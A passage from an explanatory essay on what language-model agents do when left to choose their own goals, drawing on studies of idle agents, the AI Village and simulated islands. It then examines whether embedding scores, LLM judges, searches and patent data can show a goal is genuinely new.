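The agents on the island can do this to some extent, since they write their own notes and reread them after each hourly reset. Their notes can also mislead them. One agent wrote that it should stack blocks by throwing them because placing them was unreliable. When the researchers deleted every mention of this belief, the agent built taller towers.

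## What do language-model agents choose when nobody gives them a task?

Voyager, OMNI-EPIC and LMA3 all prompt a language model with some description of what a good goal looks like. Other researchers have removed most of that guidance and let agents choose what to do. The agents' behavior then depends heavily on the model and its surroundings, and many agents do nothing.

### Agents that never start

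In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models, mostly small or older, open prompts such as "Do what you want." Each run gave the model up to 50 turns in a folder of files from an invented public service, such as a hospital planning its staffing. The researchers planted work in the files, including pending reviews and gaps in the records.

The models opened the records in 96.9% of the 1,800 runs, but only 18.7% of runs led to a new file or a self-chosen task. In 80.3% of runs, the model wrote nothing and mostly read and reread until it ran out of turns or time. The same models produced something in 16.0% of runs in a nearly empty folder, so the planted work made no clear difference. The choice of model mattered much more. Gemma-3-12B never produced anything, while Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of its runs. More than half of Apertus-8B's runs, however, produced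 only filler.

In about a third of the runs, the model stated in its reasoning that it needed an instruction. It had no way to request one, so it may have been idle in some runs just because it was waiting for a user. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was much more active and worked on a planted problem in 87% of runs. The researchers tested it only with a slightly more directed prompt, to look at the files and see what needed doing, but that prompt hardly changed the behaviour of the other nine models.

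Agents can be just as reluctant to spend money. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven agents a $5 credit card to use however they wished. Seven refused, and all three that spent the money gave it to charity.

### Projects, experiments and philosophy

The agents were busier in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025). Szeider ran six leading models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." The agent could store and retrieve notes and message a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a private note that it received at the start of the next.

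All 18 runs fitted one of three patterns. In seven, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. In four, it ran experiments on its own behaviour, and in the other seven it philosophised about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
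| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One of the Gemini experiments had a clear success test. The agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator about predictability. When the cycle began, it read its own notes first, so the prediction failed. It then predicted only the general category of its next action, which is easier.

The philosophical agents coined phrases such as "cognitive parallax" and "memory topology". Each joins two familiar words and, like "drawegg", may not express a new concept.

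Half of the models followed the same pattern in all three runs, which Szeider attributes to their training. But with only three runs, a model that chose projects 70% of the time would still have about a one-in-three chance of choosing them every time. Szeider also ran the models at temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which strongly favours the most likely answer. Low temperature can't fully explain the consistency, though, because Grok ran at temperature 0 and showed all three patterns.

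The setting probably encouraged introspection too, because the prompt described the agent's memory, cycles and operator, and there was little else to investigate. Eleven of the 18 runs were about the agent itself. No agent tried to widen the range of things it could attempt by asking for more capabilities.

### The case of the negative pheromones

One o3 run produced what looked like an invention. The agent decided to build a store of knowledge and began with ant colonies. Ant-colony algorithms search for good routes by simulating ants that leave a trail of a chemical called pheromone on the routes that work. Later ants prefer the stronger trails, and old trails evaporate.

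While studying how these algorithms fail, the agent announced a "New idea": ants could also leave "negative pheromones" on bad routes. It proposed dividing the attractiveness of a route by

1 + τₙ^γ

where τₙ is the amount of negative pheromone and γ controls how strongly it repels. With no negative pheromone, the divisor is 1 and nothing changes. With τₙ = 3 and γ = 2, the route becomes a tenth as attractive.

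The agent then analysed a version with only two routes to find out when the ants' behaviour would settle. It connected its idea to reward shaping, an existing technique that guides a learning agent with extra rewards, and concluded that negative pheromone could steer an agent away from dangerous actions. It planned an experiment in a simulated grid and wrote the Python code, but could not run it. In the last cycle, it worked through the program in its reasoning instead, predicted that the protected agent would fail much less often, and found four bugs.

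This work is competent, but the idea was not new. James Montgomery and Marcus Randall tested "anti-pheromone" in ant-colony algorithms in 2002, using standard travelling-salesman problems. Elva Robinson and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that real pharaoh's ants similarly mark unrewarding branches of a trail with a repellent. o3's training data may well have included descriptions of both. The agent had no access to the literature, so its claim to have a new idea is not evidence that the idea was new.

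Negative pheromone is at most a combinatorial novelty. It adds a penalty to an algorithm that had used only encouragement, and the link between the two is easy to understand. The agent may have devised the exact formula, but a penalty can be written in many ways.

It is also a method rather than a goal. It led to the goal of showing that an agent with the penalty fails less often than one without it. That goal has a usable success test, though this agent couldn't run the test. The goal fails the first two of the four checks because researchers had already compared algorithms with and without a repellent, and because it needs no new definition.

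### Calculators, to-do lists and the Game of Life

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* tested an agent that could run its own code. It used Qwen3-4B, which is very small by current standards, with 4 billion parameters. When the user gave the agent no task, the program prompted it to propose one. Over repeated runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, checkers for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several programs for recognising square and perfect numbers. The researchers note that these are common exercises in the training data.

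Some of the repetition came from poor memory. The agent kept a file of notes between runs, but it sometimes failed to record a finished task, or recorded the result without the task, and then proposed the same task again. The tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to save the task, the action and the outcome together. It also adjusted its choices when a user asked for more novelty, but it didn't save that request, so the effect soon disappeared.

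Larger models can be just as predictable. Ou (2026), in *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, gave coding agents a clean computer and let them set their own goals for 42 rounds. Each time Ou restarted the experiment, Claude built Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to simple rules, and OpenAI's Codex built a to-do app. The test was informal, and Ou doesn't report the number of restarts or the model versions. Ou also acknowledges that giving agents a computer with a terminal strongly encourages them to write code.

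In a further comparison, Ou told Claude to spend roughly 80% of its effort improving existing work and 20% exploring. Claude kept adding shallow features to its simulation without this guideline, but with it moved on to more advanced mathematics and began exploring continuous-space versions of the game. The work became deeper, but its theme stayed the same, and people had already studied such systems for years.

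### Free weeks in the AI Village

The longest-running record of agents choosing their own goals comes from the AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, which tracks AI capabilities. The agents are built on different companies' models, and each has its own computer and access to a shared group chat. The organisers usually set the goal, but Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents can choose their own every few weeks.

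Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the project's summaries of these weeks, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes. For example, AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*, on a week in August 2025, describes an agent making its first 512 tile in the number game 2048 and, days later, its first 128 tile. That order is impossible because players build large tiles by merging smaller ones. The summaries are therefore more reliable about the kinds of project agents chose than about the details.

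In that August week, agents played 2048 and Sudoku, wrote an eight-article newsletter about AI, and spent a lot of time documenting supposed computer faults that were probably their own mistakes. In October, the organisers ruled out documents, spreadsheets and bug reports. According to AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), the agents then turned to computer-generated art, a news digest and a bot to fetch NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day.

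The ban on documents may have widened the agents' choices, but the group's membership had also changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the art, joined on 30 September, according to AI Digest. Another agent still wrote an AI ethics framework despite the ban.

In December, the organisers asked for "something entirely new". AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) describes how two Gemini agents responded with a catalogue of supposed computer faults called the "Atlas of Friction", inventing terms such as "The Toast Blockade" and "Search Bar Resistance". The second of the four checks is for new definitions, but these mostly named faults that didn't exist. After an organiser explained that they were probably clicking in the wrong places, the two agents abandoned the project. Other agents built dashboards, answered emails or exchanged philosophical letters with people.

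By February 2026 the Village had newer models, and the organisers again encouraged something different. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) records a time capsule of the Village's history, a handbook for running the Village that grew from 7 sections to more than 45 in a day, and a timeline of 487 events. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays on how agents work together. As in Szeider's study, the agents mostly chose themselves as their subject.

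Some agents noticed this kind of bias. In one essay from that week, an agent described the essay's own form as "text, finite, extending an existing series, legible". In another, an agent asked what success might look like if nobody could measure it. The agents could question in writing how they judged what was worth doing, but this doesn't seem to have changed what they did, since they still ended the week with timelines, directories and dashboards.

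### Making up rules on the island

Cloos and colleagues left agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island, where they had much more to do than write about themselves. The agents also invented challenges. One placed eight cubes around a monument and set out to hop around the whole circle without touching the ground. The goal was familiar, since children play much the same game on furniture, but no designer had supplied it or the test for whether the agent had succeeded.

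Another agent cancelled its own record of 50 juggling catches after finding that it was picking the cube up again before the cube had really flown. It then repeated the attempt under stricter conditions. Voyager could not have revised what counted as success like this. The new test only restored the ordinary meaning of juggling, but an agent that can change its tests could in principle change them for a less familiar reason.

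A third agent made a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including a heart, an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. At the start of a session, it reviewed the figures it had already made and chose one it had not made yet. In OMNI-EPIC, the designers arranged for old tasks to be put in the prompt, whereas this agent started reviewing its past work on its own. On the three-part diagnosis, it slightly changed how it searched, while the underlying model and the standing instructions stayed the same.

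The model makes a difference here as well. A language-model judge scored Opus about five times as high as Haiku, a smaller Claude model, on each of four signs of play. But the agents' instructions described them as curious and easily bored, so their activity doesn't show what Opus would do without encouragement.

These agents had nothing to gain or lose from their choices. *OpenLife* (Masumori, 2026) argues that a truly autonomous agent would get its norms from what it needs to keep itself going. Its standard of worth would then not come from humans, but the paper also proposes using a language model as the evaluator, which would bring human judgements back in.

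### Do different models have the same ideas?

Self-chosen goals are hard to compare across such different settings. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler case, in which models answer open questions with many good answers. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 questions and compared the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same question was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

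Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, question how much these numbers show. Answers to the same question share a topic and a format, so their embeddings will be fairly close even if the ideas differ. In their tests, 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas had a similarity score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Neither study collected human answers to the same questions, so nobody knows whether people's answers would have been more varied.

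In the reanalysis, 80.5% of 750 new answers from 15 models compared time to a river, but the answers also included 36 other comparisons, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this variety using the diversity formula that Colas and colleagues had applied to LMA3's goals, with q approaching 1. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 for all the answers, but only 1.9 for the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor. Many of the rarer comparisons appeared only when a model offered a list.

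### Conventional by default, or unable to choose anything else?

These results support the claim that models' default choices are usually conventional, but they don't show that the models could choose nothing else. Seven of the 750 answers compared time to a book. If every answer has that same 7-in-750 chance of making the comparison, there is a 37% chance that it appears at least once in 50 answers and a 99% chance in 500. A few runs at a low temperature can easily miss choices that the model would make fairly often under other conditions.

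Several changes widened the range. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity of answers. Better notes reduced repetition in the small Qwen model, and reviewing old figures helped the agent on the island avoid drawing the same one twice. Other changes had less effect. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method intended to increase variety, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Kozachek and Srivastava gave their models files with plenty to work on, but the models did not become much more productive.

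More variety can also have drawbacks. Kozobarich describes TerraLingua, a simulated society in which researchers encouraged agents to be more creative. The agents made more objects at first, but they put less effort into navigating and gathering resources, and the society became less stable.

None of the interventions produced a goal that clearly passes the four checks. A model that compares time to a pickpocket instead of a river has made a less common choice, but both comparisons use concepts that people already had. Counting a model's usual choices can't show whether it is limited to such concepts in principle. These studies also didn't leave people alone with the same tools, so it is unclear how unusual people's choices would be. Visitors to Picbreeder, a website for breeding images with no set target, are a closer human parallel.

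## Do the reported novelty scores show that a goal is new?

Cell coverage and ANNECS-OMNI, the two scores used for OMNI-EPIC, compare an agent's goals with one another. To tell whether a goal is new to people, researchers must compare it with what people have already thought of. They can measure distances between embeddings, prompt a language model to judge the goal, search online, look for overlap with training text, or ask an expert. Most tests of these methods use research ideas instead of agents' goals, because published papers record earlier ideas. The results should carry over to agents' goals fairly well, since a research question also describes something to achieve.

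### Odd wording and new ideas

Suppose the record of human goals has a single entry, "Prove the parallel postulate from the other axioms", and an agent proposes two more:

- Goal A: "Coax the doctrine of the solitary neighbour line from its older siblings."
- Goal B: "Prove that nobody can prove the parallel postulate from the other axioms."

Goal A is the old goal in fancy dress. Goal B is the kind of goal that passes all four checks when judged against what existed before formal systems. The crudest possible embedding just counts how often each word appears. If novelty is 1 minus the cosine between a goal's word counts and those of the old goal, then

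novelty(A) = 1 − 5/√(10 × 14) ≈ 0.58

novelty(B) = 1 − 11/√(10 × 16) ≈ 0.13

The reworded goal scores more than four times as high as the new one.

Modern embeddings handle synonyms much better because they are trained on how people use words, so they would probably place goal A closer to the old goal. Goal B's placement is harder to fix, because a new concept has no history of use and its embedding depends on the old words that state it. A language model acting as judge has a similar problem. Today's models would identify goal B as important, but they were trained on the mathematics that followed it, and no such text exists for a concept invented last week.

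*An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) tests how well ten existing methods recognise old ideas. Liu and Zhai scored AI papers for novelty against a pool of earlier papers, then added something to the pool that should lower the score, such as a copy of the paper itself. For five of the methods, the table gives the share of papers whose score fell. A score that moved at random would fall about half the time.

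| Method | Exact copy added | Paraphrase added | A quarter of the paper's claims added, spread over several papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding distance to the nearest paper | 100% | 99% | 66% |
| Shared words | 100% | 60% | 2% |
| Claim-by-claim comparison | 73% | 49% | 43% |
| Language model with literature search | 70% | 73% | 50% |
| Language model with a summary of similar papers | 28% | 26% | 24% |

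Embedding distance does very well with copies and paraphrases. But the paraphrase only had to be closer than any other paper in the pool, so this result doesn't show that a reworded idea gets a low score when the original is missing. Real precedents are also less similar than paraphrases. Liu and Zhai found 197 cases in which a reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. Adding that work to the pool lowered the embedding score in only 25% of cases, because the score depends only on the nearest paper and the named work typically ranked about eighth.

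Scores that reward distance are also easy to game. In the Divergent Association Task, a person or model names ten words that are as different as possible, and the score is the average distance between the words' embeddings. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, wrote a simple algorithm that picks words by embedding distance. It scored 94.1, while people averaged 78.4 and language models 81.1. The best-scoring model, GPT-5.4, used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. The test did predict how well models performed at creative writing, but it didn't predict how much their answers to open questions varied. An agent could therefore fill an archive with goals whose embeddings are far apart by following a formula.

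### A language model's verdict

A judge that can reason about two goals might notice that goal B would achieve something different. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) tested this in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* with RQ-Bench, a set of 1,434 research questions they reconstructed from 746 recent computer science papers. Six language models read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five questions of their own. Two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also judged every question, scoring it from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness, and how well it addressed a gap in earlier work.

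When Gemini scored the human question alongside GPT-5.5's five, it rated at least one of the five as less obvious than the human question 79% of the time. If Gemini had ranked the six questions at random, without ties, this would have happened 83% of the time, because five of the six were GPT-5.5's.

The comparison with experts is more informative. On 50 of the questions, two experts who didn't know which questions were human also compared the human question with GPT-5.5's best of five:

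| Evaluator | GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Human question less obvious | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Both experts preferred the human questions even though GPT-5.5 had five tries. The experts agreed with each other on only 60% of the questions, so their judgements are also imprecise, but agreement between an expert and a judge was lower, at 22% to 40%. The human questions had an advantage because they came from papers among the most cited in their fields.

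The experts found that many of GPT-5.5's questions imitated the form of a research gap but stayed too close to the background papers. Embedding similarity would not have shown this. Among questions that drew on a single paper, the human ones, which the experts found less obvious, were worded more like that paper than GPT-5.5's were. The similarity scores were 0.61 for the human questions and 0.59 for GPT-5.5's with one embedding model, and 0.54 and 0.46 with another.

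The judges could detect narrowness when prompted about it directly, but they didn't lower their novelty scores for it. When Sinhahajari and colleagues rewrote Gemini's instructions so that it produced broader questions, Gemini's originality ratings for its own questions fell from 2.39 to 1.90.

Small changes to the judge's prompt can matter even more. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) collected ideas from papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference. They kept top-rated papers that most reviewers praised as original and bottom-rated papers that most called unoriginal, and excluded any on which reviewers contradicted each other. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ideas without access to the literature, and assumed that these were less novel than the best human ideas. Six models then judged which idea in each pair was more novel.

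One prompt told the judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and a second prompt left this out. On pairs that included a machine-written idea, GPT-5.4 was 52.6 percentage points less accurate with the second prompt, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. The 55.8% figure doesn't depend on the assumption about Claude's ideas, since two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

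Some judges did much better. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged one idea at a time, it scored 88.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines the two kinds of error. All six judges are also older than today's best models. But a computer science professor who read 30 of the pairs without knowing the sources chose the human idea every time, including in 25 pairs that Opus 4.6 had got wrong.

Giving the judge related papers helped some models and made others worse. One judge first agreed with the reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel. When the researchers added papers on each concept, it reversed its verdict on the grounds that the idea only joined existing parts. Almost any idea, including the best ones, can be described that way, so a judge that reasons like this will call almost everything a recombination.

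A model's novelty rating can be unreliable even when its explanation is sensible. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) tested models on 1,381 research ideas that reviewers had rated for novelty. The models gave reasons much like the reviewers', but their ratings often differed.

A novelty score can also agree with reviewers without measuring novelty. RAG-Novelty, the last method in the table from Liu and Zhai, gives a language model a summary of similar papers and has it rate a paper. Its ratings correlated at 0.69 with reviewers' scores for technical novelty, on a set of papers that reviewers had rated especially high or low. But the correlation hardly changed when the researchers swapped in summaries meant for other papers. The ratings mostly reflected quality. In that set, whether reviewers had called a paper novel correctly predicted whether the conference accepted it 93.5%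 of the time.

### Searching for a precedent

OMNI-EPIC's researchers searched online for environments like theirs and found no matches, but a search can miss a precedent. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, measured how often this happens. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new research proposals. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognised the copying about 89% of the time when given a proposal together with its source. But when they had to find the source through a literature search, GPT-4o caught 69% and Claude 51%.

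Overlap with existing text is even weaker evidence of whether a goal is new. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 disguised papers that Gupta and Pruthi gave it. They also describe a machine-written proposal whose "resonance graph" was a weighted adjacency matrix, a standard table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. The rest of the proposal matched a published paper step by step. Checking a goal against a model's training text can reveal that the model memorised a sentence, but a lack of overlap shows only that the wording is new. A new goal can also be mistaken for an old one, because a goal written in plain English will share many short phrases with older text.

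Experts can recognize an existing idea in new wording, but what they find depends on what they are looking for. In an earlier study, experts rated machine-written research proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi instead told 13 experts to presume plagiarism and look for the sources. The experts examined 50 machine-written documents, including four proposals that the earlier study had published as examples. They traced 24% of the documents, including two of the four published examples, to existing work whose authors confirmed the match. The share rises to 36% when cases where the original authors couldn't be reached are included.

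These instructions probably made the experts too suspicious. In four cases, the original authors thought the resemblance was much weaker than the expert had claimed. The experts also examined no human-written proposals, so nobody knows how many of those would have failed the same test. Most of the documents came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and the rate may be lower for newer models. Still, an expert's favourable opinion is not strong evidence that a goal is new if the expert hasn't looked for precedents.

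### New compared with which record?

Judges do better when they have a short and complete record to compare with. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, tested this with agents that entered ten Kaggle machine-learning competitions. Three people rated 300 attempts from 0 to 4 for how much each differed from the earlier attempts in the same run. GPT-5's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.73. The correlation was 0.64 for embedding distance to the nearest earlier attempt and 0.51 for the share of new concepts in an attempt.

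The rating scale borrows Boden's terms, with 1 for "combinational", 2 for "exploratory" and 4 for "transformational". It treats them as degrees of novelty, though Boden meant them as different kinds. Switching from a single model to a combination of several counts as exploratory, although data scientists do this routinely. A high rating therefore means that the agent changed its approach a lot, which is useful to know, but the new approach may already be well known.

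Bhushan and colleagues then looked for solutions that were new in history. For each competition, they collected 877 to 3,747 public solutions, used embeddings to find those nearest to an agent's attempt, and had GPT-5 rate the attempt's novelty against them. An agent based on GPT-5 averaged 1.42, compared with 0.74 for human solutions at gold-medal level. Only 21% of the agent's runs did well enough for any medal.

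For comparison, the researchers also rated solutions to the wrong competition, such as a method for classifying images among solutions to a text problem. These averaged 2.39, the highest score of all. The researchers take the gap between 1.42 and 2.39 as a sign that the agent's novelty was not aimless. That seems fair, but it also means that a solution can get a high novelty score by ignoring the task.

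"New in history" is also too broad a description because, as Bhushan and colleagues acknowledge, each competition's record contains only what people posted for it. A standard method from another part of machine learning would count as new if no competitor had posted it. The human ratings covered only differences from earlier attempts, so they don't show whether GPT-5's historical ratings are accurate.

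The problem is larger for open-ended agents because no comparable record of human goals exists. People write down research ideas to get credit for them, but they have no such reason to record a goal like drumming on a pot.

### Measures that ignore the wording

Another approach is to look at what a task demands of the agents that attempt it. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, did this with simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. Their program invents courses and trains a walker for each, without a language model. To measure how new a course is, it runs every current and past walker on it. It then cuts off very low and very high scores, which reveal little about what the walkers could still learn, and replaces the scores with ranks spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. If r(E) is the list of ranks for course E, and E₁ to E₅ are the five courses with the most similar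 lists, then

novelty(E) = ⅕ Σ ‖r(E) − r(Eₖ)‖

where ‖…‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose five walkers have ranks of 0.5, 0.25, 0, −0.25 and −0.5 on flat ground. The last one walks with a leg raised, which wastes energy. On a course full of stumps, the raised leg helps, so this walker moves to first place and the others each drop one place. The distance between the two courses is √(4 × 0.25² + 1²) ≈ 1.12. Changing only the flat course's color or the wording of its description would leave the ranks the same, so the distance would be 0.

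In the walkers' original obstacle courses, this measure led to the same variety and difficulty as a hand-designed one, but it took about 82% more computation. However, it needs no description of the course, so the researchers could let a neural network draw the landscapes, including shapes that nobody had a name for.

Of the two goals about the parallel postulate, this measure would handle goal A perfectly. Anyone who achieved goal A would also have achieved the old goal, so the two would rank mathematicians in the same way. The measure would work less well for goal B. In Euclid's time, every mathematician would have failed at both goal B and the old goal, so the measure couldn't have distinguished the two goals, just as it can't distinguish any goal that nobody can achieve yet from an impossible one.

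Luck creates the opposite problem. If the task is to guess a coin flip, the ranks will differ each time, so every copy of the task may look new. Averaging over many attempts would fix this but would take more compute.

To use such a measure on goals from a language model, researchers would need a varied set of agents that could attempt each goal. OMNI-EPIC already trains a separate robot for each task, but running 200 robots on 200 tasks would take 40,000 trials. Agents based on the same language model would be easier to assemble, but they would probably fail at the same things and produce few differences in rank. The measure would also depend entirely on accurate success tests. With OMNI-EPIC's faulty test for climbing a wall, for example, agents would be ranked by their skill at touching walls.

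Even then, an unusual ranking would show only that a task differs from the others in the archive. It would be evidence about whether people had set such a task before only if the archive included a large collection of tasks that people have already set. A task such as a race on stilts can also require an unusual mix of skills without involving a new concept.

Other measures avoid human vocabulary but have their own limits. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's compression measure would require researchers to track an agent's learning closely, and it would show what was new to that agent, not to people. Researchers could also look for unfamiliar concepts inside a trained network, as they have with AlphaZero's chess, but it is much harder to tell which concepts came from people when the network was trained on human text.

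The fourth check, whether a goal leads to others, may be the easiest to test through behaviour. Wang and colleagues tried to train new walkers directly on courses that earlier walkers had learned to cross, using the same amount of computation. This worked for some courses from early in a run, but rarely for later ones. Making the ground gradually rougher didn't help much either. The original walkers had evidently needed something from the other courses.

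Researchers could test a single goal by deleting it from an agent's archive, rerunning the agent, and checking whether the later goals still appear. Because runs vary randomly, they would have to do this many times, with and without the goal. One full run of Enhanced POET took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, so they would need much shorter runs or a good guess about which goals to delete.

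## Do people do more than recombine when they invent goals?

Most of the goals examined so far recombine things people had already written about. A common reply is that people only recombine too, so this is no criticism of a language model. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, supports this reply with an analysis that described each of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions as a combination. Simonton says the same of ideas that Boden would call transformational, such as Einstein's special theory of relativity.

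A result of 200 out of 200 suggests that nothing could have failed the test. People have to explain new ideas in words that others already know, so anyone who looks for familiar parts will find some. Familiar parts don't rule out a new goal. The goal of proving a statement unprovable, for example, passes all four checks even though it can be defined in familiar words. So people might only recombine, but in a way that today's agents don't.

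### Inventions as combinations

The economist W. Brian Arthur gives a more informative version of the claim in *The structure of invention* (2007). He defines a technology as a means to a purpose. It works by exploiting some effect, and its parts are themselves technologies. Inventing something means linking a purpose with an effect that can serve it, then solving the problems this raises, and the problems those raise, until existing parts can handle each one.

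Ernest Lawrence's cyclotron, a machine for accelerating charged particles, combined known ideas. Physics students already knew that electric fields speed up charged particles and that magnetic fields bend their paths into circles. Lawrence read a proposal to send particles through a row of tubes, with a push at each gap, and calculated that the row would have to be impractically long. He realised that two tubes bent into half-circles would be enough, because a magnet could send the particles through the same two gaps repeatedly. Kary Mullis similarly said of the method he invented for copying DNA that "every step involved had been done already".

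This account explains how people reach goals more than how they choose them. Lawrence wanted to accelerate particles before he had any idea how. But Arthur also describes inventions that begin with an effect, often noticed by accident, and are given a purpose later. Ore smelting probably began this way. LMA3's relabeler also starts with what the agent has done and then describes it as a goal.

Patent records make it possible to count combinations. The US Patent Office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new, and it has about 161,000 codes. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, treated the codes as building blocks and tracked them through the patents granted from 1790 to 2010. They found that 77% of patents had at least two codes. Patents with a single code made up nearly half of the total in the nineteenth century but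 only about 12% by the end of the period. If P is the number of patents and C the number of different sets of codes that inventors have used, then

ΔC ≈ 0.6 ΔP

About 60% of patents had a set of codes that no earlier patent had, and the rest reused an earlier set. This ratio stayed about the same for nearly two centuries.

New codes, by contrast, became much rarer after about 1870. In a working paper, Leeuw, Lobo and Strumsky also used patent codes to separate the sources of novelty and found "a very limited role for the development of original technologies". They report that reuse has recently overtaken recombination as the source of most new patents, which is hard to reconcile with a steady 60%. Lobo and Strumsky worked on both papers, so the findings aren't independent, but in both, original technologies are rare.

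I think the patent figures exaggerate how rare new technologies are. Patents had accumulated about 150,000 technology codes by the late nineteenth century, which leaves only about 11,000 for everything since, including aeroplanes, computers and genetic engineering. This is probably because the Patent Office applies each new code to all the earlier patents that fit. If examiners created a code in 1960 and found one matching patent from 1865, the technology would apparently be dated to 1865, even if nobody at the time had thought of it as a distinct kind of thing.

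The codes are also a poor guide to importance. The patent for recombinant DNA became a foundation of the biotechnology industry, but 20 of its 24 codes come from a single class of technology, which makes it look like a fairly narrow combination.

### Made-up games as programs

Patents are about means, but a few researchers have studied how people make up goals. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space in one supermarket's car park. Possibly nobody had tried this before, and it is easy to tell whether he succeeded. But the goal needs no new definition, so it fails the second of the four checks. Most human goals would fail it too, so agents aren't unusual in this respect.

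Davidson and colleagues put people in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a game for one player. The researchers collected 98 games and translated each by hand into a short program that scores someone's play. In the pair g = (z, R), the participants supplied the description z and the researchers turned it into R.

The researchers then counted the structures in these programs, ignoring which objects were involved. Of the 126 structures, the five most common accounted for 47.5% of all uses, and three of those are enough to describe throwing a ball into a bin. Another 63 structures appeared only once. One player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk, a rule that needed two of these one-off structures.

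To see how far recombination could go, Davidson and colleagues built a program that invents games without a language model. It scores each game g as

f(g) = θ · φ(g)

where φ(g) is a list of 89 features of the game and θ holds their weights. The program learned the weights by comparing the human games with randomly damaged copies. It then mutated and crossed games, keeping the best of each kind.

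One hundred people rated a mixture of human and generated games without knowing which was which. Ratings for generated games of the same kind as a human game didn't differ significantly from those for the human games on any of seven scales, including fun and creativity. Generated games of kinds that no participant had invented were rated less human-like, less fun and harder to understand. One combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks, and nothing connected the two activities. Boden's requirement of an intelligible link seems to have been the hardest for the program to meet.

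These results support the reply for ordinary goals, but they can't show that people never add a new part. The researchers developed the programming language to describe games like these, so every game translated into it had to be a composition of its parts. If a participant had invented something the language couldn't express, the researchers would have had to extend the language or leave something out, and they acknowledge that the translation probably did lose something. The games were also set in a bedroom full of toys, where people are unlikely to come up with a new concept.

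### What a new part makes possible

Arthur's own account contains the best argument against the reply. Inventions exploit effects, and people sometimes discover new ones. As scientists came to understand electricity between about 1800 and 1875, they found induction, electromagnetic radiation and several other effects, which inventors used to make the telegraph, the electric motor, the telephone and eventually radio. Quantum physics later led to the laser and the transistor. An inventor in 1750 could have spent a lifetime combining existing devices without ever aiming to detect a radio wave.

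A rare addition can matter so much because it can combine with every existing part. Adding one part to a stock of n parts creates n new pairs and n(n − 1)/2 new triples. With 161,000 patent codes, one more code allows 161,000 new pairs and about 13 billion new triples. Nearly all of them will be useless, like the espresso-making toothbrush that Youn and colleagues give as an example, so the count measures only how many combinations there are to search.

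Some evidence suggests that the search is worthwhile. In *New Ideas in Invention*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2015) used the text of nearly every US patent granted from 1836 to 2010 to identify the ideas behind each invention. They found that inventions that built on new ideas early were more likely to lead to further inventions. New patent codes also appear occasionally. One covers testing and measuring with superconductors that work above 30 kelvin, which physicists discovered only in 1986.

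The reply is therefore right about most human inventions and wrong about some of the most important ones. But it would be unfair to expect an agent to match those in a short run. Suppose that one human idea in ten thousand introduces a new part. An agent that was exactly as inventive as people would then have a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

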